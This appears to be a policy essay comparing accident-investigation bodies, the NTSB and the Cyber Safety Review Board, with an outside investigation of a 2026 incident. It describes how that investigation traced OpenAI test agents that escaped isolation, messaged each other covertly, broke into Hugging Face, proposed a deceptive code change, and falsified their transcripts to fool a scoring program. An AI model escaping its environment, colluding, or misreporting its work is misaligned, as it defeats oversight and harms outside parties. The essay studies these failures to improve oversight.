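Much of the NTSB's analysis examined why Uber had depended so heavily on the safety driver. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. Uber had nevertheless cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. A camera recorded each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the videos they did watch showed 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had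 reviewed this driver's video, though she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber's test division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager. Its drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-road, which the software had no provision for. The NTSB listed the company's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross mid-road, possibly under the influence of drugs.

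The NTSB then made six recommendations. It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system. It asked Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test, with a plan for inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the applications. It asked an association of state motor vehicle officials to urge other states to do the same. The other two recommendations were for NHTSA to make it mandatory, rather than voluntary, for companies to submit safety assessments of their test programmes, and to evaluate those assessments.

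Uber had fixed most of the technical faults by the time the report appeared, 20 months after the crash. It kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, kept an object's tracking history when the system reclassified it, removed the one-second pause and went back to having two crew members in each car. It expected the safety management system to take four or five years to put in place, but sold its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora, about a year after the report.

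The NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) met the deadline but did not later make the assessments compulsory. The 2021 standing order required companies to report crashes, which is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to show in advance that a test is safe.

### Tesla's silence

The NTSB had already learned that it could do little when a manufacturer ignored its recommendations. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed its investigation the following January without finding a defect. The NTSB finished its own in September 2017 and recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict automation to the conditions it was designed for and get better at detecting when a driver had stopped paying attention. Most of the manufacturers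 replied with plans to improve detection, and by the time of the Tempe report the NTSB rated the overall response acceptable.

Tesla didn't reply. In March 2018, another of its cars on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 70 mph, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone. Tesla was a party to the NTSB's investigation but began publishing its own account of the crash, which emphasised the driver's inattention. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party within three weeks of the crash, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. Tesla could no longer take part in the investigation, but it still had to provide data.

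When the board met to adopt the Mountain View report in February 2020, its chairman complained that Tesla had gone 881 days without formally answering the 2017 recommendations. The board rated the lack of response unacceptable and asked the regulator, NHTSA, to examine whether Autopilot's limits and drivers' foreseeable misuse of it made the cars unreasonably dangerous.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings to drivers. Four months later NHTSA began to examine whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued. Tesla made roughly the kind of change the NTSB wanted, but more than six years after the NTSB asked for it, and under pressure from an agency that could compel it. The NTSB may have contributed to the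 change, but the emergency-vehicle crashes probably contributed more.

### Crashes that the manufacturer doesn't hear about

Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, had the same weakness. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords travelling at over 70 mph hit stationary cars and killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Ford's monitoring camera gave a warning after a driver looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Nearly ten years after Williston, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in every new car with this kind of automation.

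The investigators also found gaps in the evidence. No federal rule requires carmakers to record what the automation was doing before a crash. The Fords did not record whether the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit was on. Ford's data transmissions, which needed the owner's consent, didn't include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company could be slow to learn of a crash it was supposed to report. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's crash data were probably incomplete, and recommended compulsory recording and automatic crash notification.

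If a reporting law, for AI or any other product, requires companies to report only the incidents they know about, a company that monitors its product carefully will look worse than one that doesn't.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's most persistent problem with regulators began in September 2025, when one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta without crashing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* shows that the agency learned of this from a media report. NHTSA opened an evaluation in October. In Austin, Texas, school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. By late November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether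 it had done so. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall for a fault that made its stopped cars start moving again before a school bus had finished loading. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that every affected car already had the software fix, which was simple to arrange because Waymo owned them all.

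The violations continued, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo's chief safety officer welcomed the chance to explain the company's approach and said that none of the incidents had involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He also said that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

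The best-documented incident took place in Austin on 12 January. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a message asking a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

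An examination of the software alone might have missed the assistant in Michigan, who gave the car a wrong answer. It is still unclear why the assistant gave that answer, what the assistant could see, and whether the car should have accepted it when its own cameras were pointing at the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause. Talk 1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* that the agency has added a similar incident from 25 March to the investigation. Koopman, a safety researcher, predicted in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take the usual 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. By early December 2026 the agency had published only preliminary facts on both Waymo cases and had made no recommendations.

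NHTSA has moved faster, with mixed results. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus violations it had identified came after Waymo finished installing a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, the blog Bot Mutiny reported in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

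Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, days after California barred its cars from freeways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, which could enter closed freeway lanes or fail to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

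A recall can reach a whole fleet in weeks, but its success depends on a correct diagnosis. In its new query, NHTSA will look for the causes of the later violations, so the regulator is now doing some of the investigator's work. The NTSB may still find something that NHTSA and Waymo have missed, though possibly in software that Waymo no longer uses.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath the car for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

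Cruise had video of all this. Its staff met regulators the next day and played the video but didn't mention the dragging, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said Cruise had not shown it that part. Cruise's written report to NHTSA under the standing order also left out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to let the video show what happened without describing it, and that a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report.

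The NTSB did not investigate this crash. It could have demanded the full recording, and an experienced investigator would surely have asked what the car did after it first stopped. Instead, the regulators' understanding of the crash depended for a while on what Cruise chose to point out. The omission was discoverable because the missing few seconds of video showed something anybody would recognise as important. If an AI developer left out one of several hundred transcripts, an investigator might have no reason to suspect it existed.

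### Britain's inspectors

Britain has legislated for specialist investigators while it still has few self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for the transport secretary to appoint inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. Under the Act, their job is to identify and reduce risks, not to assign blame or liability. They will be able to enter premises, examine and remove evidence, and require people to provide information. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which addresses the problem in the Cruise case.

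The inspectors are not expected to start work soon. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, and there will be no authorised vehicles for them to investigate until the authorisation scheme opens.

### Why cars are the easier case

Waymo develops the software, owns the cars and runs the remote assistance service, so an investigator can get nearly all the evidence from one company. Waymo can also fix every car at once. With a general-purpose model, as in the heater case, several companies each hold part of the evidence.

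A road crash also leaves evidence that the company doesn't control. In Tempe, this included a damaged car, a driver's phone, and a lit street that investigators could visit at the same hour. In Austin, the buses had cameras. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, the only evidence outside the companies' own systems may be a screenshot. It may also be harder to say what the chatbot should have done, whereas Texas law is clear about stopping for a school bus.

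Self-driving cars record a lot of data because their developers need it to improve the cars. Driver-assistance cars can record much less, and their manufacturers sell them to private owners, who decide where to use the automation and whether to share the data. Ford's position is therefore more like an AI developer's than Waymo's is, and it was in the Ford investigation that the NTSB found the records inadequate.

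## The US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

For about three years the United States had a rough equivalent of the NTSB for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated serious computer security failures and recommended changes, but could not make rules or punish anyone. Its most important review concerned Microsoft, which, like a large AI developer, ran a system that thousands of organisations depended on and could not inspect. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025 and had not announced replacements by late November 2026.

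### A committee inside a department

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered it that September. It was to operate "in an advisory capacity only", according to DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). Its first members joined in February 2022. Unlike the NTSB, the board had no statute of its own.

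The board's members were senior officials and outside specialists who served part-time alongside their usual jobs. Eight of the twelve who took part in the Microsoft review represented federal bodies, and the other four came from Verizon, a bank, a think tank and a non-profit security organisation. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, each had a representative on the board and also gave it evidence, two roles that the NTSB keeps separate.

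The board could not choose its own cases. It had to convene after any incident serious enough for the government to set up a special coordination group. Otherwise, only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a review, according to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). It also could not compel organisations to give it access, so it relied on their cooperation.

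### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board's first review began in February 2022 and concerned Log4j, a free software component that programs around the world use to keep logs. Researchers had discovered exploitable flaws in it in late 2021. The board predicted that the problem would be endemic, and in December 2023 the internet company Cloudflare reported that Log4j was still a top target.

The Log4j flaw was much like a flaw in an AI model that many deployers use, since one faulty component exposed a huge number of organisations. But each organisation had to find and update its own copies, as deployers would if they had downloaded a model's weights instead of using it through an API.

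The second review covered Lapsus$, a group of hackers who broke into large companies by simple methods and extorted them. The board recommended that the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, act against "SIM swaps", in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number. The commission adopted rules in November 2023, and its chairwoman said it was following the board's recommendation. This is the clearest case of a board review leading to a binding rule.

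Lapsus$ was a questionable choice of subject for the board. Greene led the White House team that drafted Biden's order and later sat on the board. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025), he argues that the board should review specific incidents, and only where it can learn something that others can't. The security industry had already published a good deal about Lapsus$.

### The stolen key

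When somebody signs in to Microsoft's email service, the company issues a digital pass called a token and signs it with a secret key. The email system accepts tokens with a valid signature, so anyone who steals the key can forge them. In May 2023 hackers linked to China began forging tokens. They entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China were among the victims.

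The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how a single key gave such wide access. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it was still replacing such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a large outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed it to be used to access business and government accounts too.

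The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion in June 2023, when an alert it had written itself detected unusual access to mailboxes. The alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", depended on a detailed log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which the Commerce Department didn't have. Microsoft switched the logging on for Commerce after the intrusion, but could not supply the earlier records because it had never collected them.

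AI deployers could easily be in Commerce's position. How well a deployer can investigate its own incident may depend on what the developer or cloud company chose to record and which subscription the deployer bought.

### What Microsoft couldn't explain

The board received the case in August 2023 and finished its report in March 2024, after interviewing 20 organisations. Microsoft gave it briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked the company for its "full cooperation".

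Microsoft still could not explain how the hackers had obtained the key. Its staff had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from theft by an insider to a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption. Microsoft suspected a connection with a 2021 break-in, when the same hackers had entered its network through the laptop of an engineer at a company it had bought, but it had no direct evidence. The board could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys. Microsoft lacked the logs that would have shown when or how the key left its systems, so a subpoena would not have helped, as in the door plug case.

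CISA tried to recreate the attack but couldn't forge a token without the stolen key. It imitated the later steps and concluded from them that the hackers must have left traces in the premium log. An AI investigator without the model's weights would face a similar limit, because she could test a deployer's prompt and tools only with another model.

The review revealed more about Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 the company wrote in a blog post that the most probable explanation for the theft was that a system had crashed in 2021 and the snapshot of its memory contained the key. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a snapshot containing the key. It told the board so in November but did not correct the post. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It also maintained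 that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed the post would think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. Microsoft added a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the board's report.

This exchange is good evidence for having an outside investigator, even a weak one. Customers reading the blog post could not have known that Microsoft no longer believed it. The board knew only because it had asked and Microsoft had answered honestly. The board's main leverage was that it was about to publish.

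### A verdict on culture

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Culture is hard for investigators to establish, and the board inferred Microsoft's from a series of decisions. It accepted that any one of the failings might have been understandable.

The board's strongest evidence came from Microsoft's competitors. It interviewed all the large American cloud companies and found that the others had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had redesigned its systems after hackers broke into them in 2009, and now recorded credentials as it issued them so that it could recognise a forgery. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys. Each technical safeguard the board recommended was already in use at one or more of these companies, so Microsoft could not easily claim that any of the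 safeguards was impractical. The competitors stood to gain from a report that made Microsoft look careless, but the main facts against Microsoft, such as the abandoned key replacement, came from Microsoft itself. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the result a "well-earned rebuke" and said the board had given the company the benefit of the doubt.

The report made 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific timelines, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved. It wanted all cloud companies to give customers the important logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. For logs that would reveal the theft of a key, it wanted that period to cover the whole time the key was in use and at least two years afterwards.

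### One supplier, a billion customers

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by directing all staff to "Do Security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Greene considers this a remarkable result for a board less than three years old. Joyce (2024), also a former board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* soon after the report that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its foundations.

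The board deserves only part of the credit for Microsoft's changes. Microsoft had announced its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, four months before the report. It had also stopped charging for some of the detailed logs before the report came out. In January 2024 it disclosed that another group of hackers, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had got into its corporate email. The board probably strengthened a change already under way, and it certainly made it harder for Microsoft to stop halfway.

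The government's response is harder to trace. Seven of the recommendations were mainly for federal agencies, including CISA and the office that approves cloud services for government use. The NTSB's staff track the outcome of each recommendation. Greene suggested that the Cyber Safety Review Board's staff could do similar work between reviews, which would also keep them occupied.

The board completed three reviews in three years, while the NTSB's members adopted 18 reports in 2025 alone. But a repair to Microsoft's sign-in system protects all of the company's more than a billion customers, including those too small to review their own logs. For the same reason, an AI investigation body could be worth having even if it investigated only one serious failure a year at the few largest developers. It would miss incidents that began with a deployer's prompt or tools, and it would need some other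 way to learn which failures to investigate.

### Rivals and part-timers

Critics had raised objections before the Microsoft report, at a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, compared the board to an NTSB made up of the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Airlines executive. She thought the first two reports were simple and consensual because busy people with other jobs could not investigate thoroughly. She wanted an independent agency with full-time staff.

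John Miller, who represented a technology trade association, told the senators that some of its members valued the industry's expertise, while others feared that people from a handful of companies would be biased against competitors. In the Microsoft review, DHS dealt with this by recusing four members. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the technology to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside.

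Herr is right about the expertise, but people from the industry can contribute it without having a vote, as they do in the NTSB's party system. An AI board would have even more reason to work this way, since the people who best understand a developer's models usually work for that developer or a rival.

Wheeler opposed giving subpoena power to the board as it stood. She said industry members might use it against competitors, and officials might use it to regulate indirectly. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which DHS had already drafted, would have partly addressed these concerns by leaving subpoena decisions to the federal members, by a two-thirds vote. It would also have barred governments from taking enforcement action against a company based solely on documents the company had volunteered. Subpoenaed documents would not have had this protection, which would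 have given companies a reason to cooperate early. The bill would also have kept the board's reports out of civil damages suits, as the law does for the NTSB's, and let the board start a review by its own vote. But the secretary of homeland security would still have appointed every member. Congress did not enact the bill.

### Salt Typhoon and the empty board

The board's fourth review concerned Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who had broken into American telecoms networks. The review showed that placing the board inside DHS could cause serious problems. CISA was helping the victims to respond, and companies feared that it would pass what they told it to the board. Greene, who was also a senior CISA official, spent much of late 2024 assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that they were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with law enforcement and intelligence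 agencies than with CISA.

He concluded that the board should move away from CISA and should not begin a review until the incident is over. The first suggestion seems sound, but the second would be risky for AI, because a company may delete transcripts within weeks. Investigators could instead order companies to preserve their records immediately and delay the interviews. The DHS draft would have given the board a similar power over communications and cloud companies.

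The Salt Typhoon review ended with the change of president. On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary terminated the memberships of the department's advisory committees, in a memo that cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also emptied a separate AI Safety and Security Board. The review board never published an account of Salt Typhoon. An administration could not have emptied the NTSB by cancelling an advisory committee, because Congress created the offices its members hold.

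Four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring the board back in May 2025. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House homeland security committee, wanted DHS to review the board's structure first because he saw no mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest. The administration has not formally abolished the board. Greene noted in September 2025 that Biden's order was still in force, although Trump had repealed others on cybersecurity.

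The vacancy attracted attention again in November 2026. Within six days, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, the FAA stopped departures across the country, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and a classified network went down at the National Security Agency. Officials did not attribute any of the failures to hackers. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported that the organisations mostly investigated themselves and that no federal agency published an account covering all the failures. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, wanted an independent body to test the growing suspicion that the outages were connected to AI and the rush to patch flaws it had discovered. The old board might not have reviewed them, since it never reviewed an accidental outage.

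Two bills would create a successor that also covers AI. In September Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power. On 17 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would put a new board inside CISA, the same arrangement that had made companies wary during Salt Typhoon. Both bills went to committee and will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

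## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The United States had no working board that could investigate, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had had no members for 18 months and the NTSB covers only transport. OpenAI instead invited three outside researchers, who spent six days on its premises and published a 91-page report in August. They had the skills, plenty of computing power and the company's cooperation, but no authority to demand anything.

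In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent must break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those joined the attack, which reached Hugging Face's main systems between 11 and 13 July. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

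### Half the evidence each

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but the company did not know whose model had powered them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, about activity inside its network. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff who investigated it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. They told Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

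Once both companies were looking into the incident, they matched their evidence in about a day, and an accident investigation body could hardly have been faster. The delay came earlier, in the week after Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, when OpenAI's staff didn't yet know that their agents had attacked anyone. A body that relied on developers to report incidents would have heard nothing from OpenAI that week. It might have heard from Hugging Face, but Hugging Face couldn't identify the developer.

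Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers. OpenAI later had to lift similar restrictions for the outside researchers. Other investigators of AI agents are likely to have the same problem, so a public investigator would need either developers' agreement in advance to lift such restrictions or a capable model of its own.

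### Six days in three visits

By 24 July AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI had promised a technical report and a review with outside advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A few days later METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, called on companies to log such incidents. It also called for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and the first visit began that evening.

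*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. The three took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth, mostly to have AI analyse the data. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, then invited them back twice, each time allowing them to process more tokens (words or parts of words) per minute.

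| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 285 | 40 million |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | 180 million |
| 15 to 16 August | A further set of 1,196, with some overlap | 400 million |

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

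The agreement guaranteed that the researchers could publish the general scope and terms of their work. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed some details of how it had trained the research model and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The researchers included labelled paraphrases of others. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. In their judgement, the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

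### What OpenAI kept out of scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator control of an internal service on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. But agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and they kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

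The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents cooperated and whether they concealed what they were doing. Six of the seven resembled questions that METR had published the day before. OpenAI added the other, about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. That question turned out to be a good one, though a sceptic might suspect OpenAI of wanting to share the blame with the people who wrote the test.

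METR's published list of questions also included whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left these out. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

An accident investigation body would have wanted to start with some of those excluded subjects, because OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were doing much the same, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI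 repaired the affected service. The leaders in charge of the response did not realise how significant the messages were, and testing resumed on 7 July.

This chronology comes from OpenAI. The outside researchers' remit did not include asking the staff on call what they understood on 27 June, whom they told, or whether they felt free to stop an important test. The NTSB got some of its best evidence on the Washington and Tempe crashes from questions like these. An investigation of the Washington collision with an equivalent scope would have covered the last two minutes of the flight and left out the FAA's failure to review the helicopter route.

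Dividing the work made some sense. METR and Redwood specialise in how models behave, and OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its findings about the break-in. But OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep an expert's work confidential. Microsoft had cited legal privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board questioned it about its misleading blog post.

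### More than anyone could read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person more than a working week to read. Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, one person would have needed more than 30 years to read all 1,300.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. A public body could afford this, since the credits were worth less than 0.3 per cent of the NTSB's annual budget, though few incidents would justify spending so much. Reliability was a bigger problem. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers took some time to catch such errors and expect that others remain.

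GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and its summaries tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description. The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second AI agent check the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the change. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

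Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI would have allowed the use of a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Running the same transcripts through an unrelated model would have been a sensible check, and Hugging Face had already shown that an open-weight model could do forensic work.

The late arrival of the fuller data may have done as much harm as the AI's mistakes. OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages, and the researchers took it for a stage of some project. On their last visit, with about four times as many transcripts, they discovered that it was the name of an agent that had handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a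 deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt, who wrote afterwards that their understanding of the whole event had "shifted greatly" on that visit. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan of two days, the researchers would probably have published a partly mistaken account in good faith.

The investigators could not have known at the start what they were missing, as with Boeing's study in the TWA 800 case. But OpenAI seems to have supplied too little information because its search was too narrow, and it corrected this when the researchers pointed out the gaps.

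### Records that the agents had changed

About 7 per cent of the transcripts were false in places because agents had misrepresented what they had done. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious trials. According to their written reasoning, the agents meant to fool the scoring program, not people.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the AI agents that searched for false entries missed some, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The researchers also looked for subtler or larger falsifications and found none. They argued that if any had occurred, they should have seen some intermediate cases. That is reasonable, but a successful falsification might leave no evidence.

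Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent could alter the record of its own actions to improve its score, so investigators will need a second record that the agent could not reach. In Tempe, the NTSB compared Uber's logs with data from modules that Volvo had fitted. Hugging Face's logs could have provided the same check here. The transcripts did match Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access, but both of the researchers' main datasets came from OpenAI.

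They did test how complete those datasets were, by taking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From the results, they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board in the week of the attack. A public body could make this check routine, because it requires only a sample of messages and doesn't depend on the company's assurance that it has handed everything over.

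### The model that nobody could run

The researchers had no access to the research model behind most of the attack, so they could not replay the incident with it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The company had encrypted and quarantined the model, which was prudent after it had just broken into another company and also preserved the weights as evidence.

Replay could have helped separate the possible causes. An investigator could give the model the same tasks without a way to exchange messages, give it only solvable tasks, or tell it plainly that it may stop. If the attacks disappeared under one of these conditions and persisted under the others, that would be much stronger evidence of the cause than the agents' own written reasons.

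OpenAI ran a limited test of this kind itself. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation the company built to measure how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The model's tendency to do so could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. The blog post doesn't identify the model, and the outside researchers had no remit to check OpenAI's claims.

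AI developers had already given outsiders access to unreleased models. Earlier in the year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each let METR use their most capable internal models for a trial assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An investigator with the power to compel access could have required OpenAI to run the locked model in a sealed environment, and could have chosen the tests.

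### Why the agents attacked

Hugging Face, OpenAI and the outside researchers each published an account, and each had evidence that the others lacked.

| Account | Main evidence | Strongest on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agent logs that it recovered from an outside server | What the agents did on its systems | Had to guess at the motive |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, training records and transcripts | Origins in training, missed warnings | Investigated itself |
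| METR and Redwood | Transcripts, messages, conversations with OpenAI researchers | How and why the agents cooperated | Used mainly what OpenAI supplied |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's detailed timeline at length. In that timeline, Hugging Face established that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. It inferred, as an outsider naturally would, that the agents had come to steal the answers.

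METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They had also read the research paper behind the test and expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to the transcripts, they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check the agents were trying to get around, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

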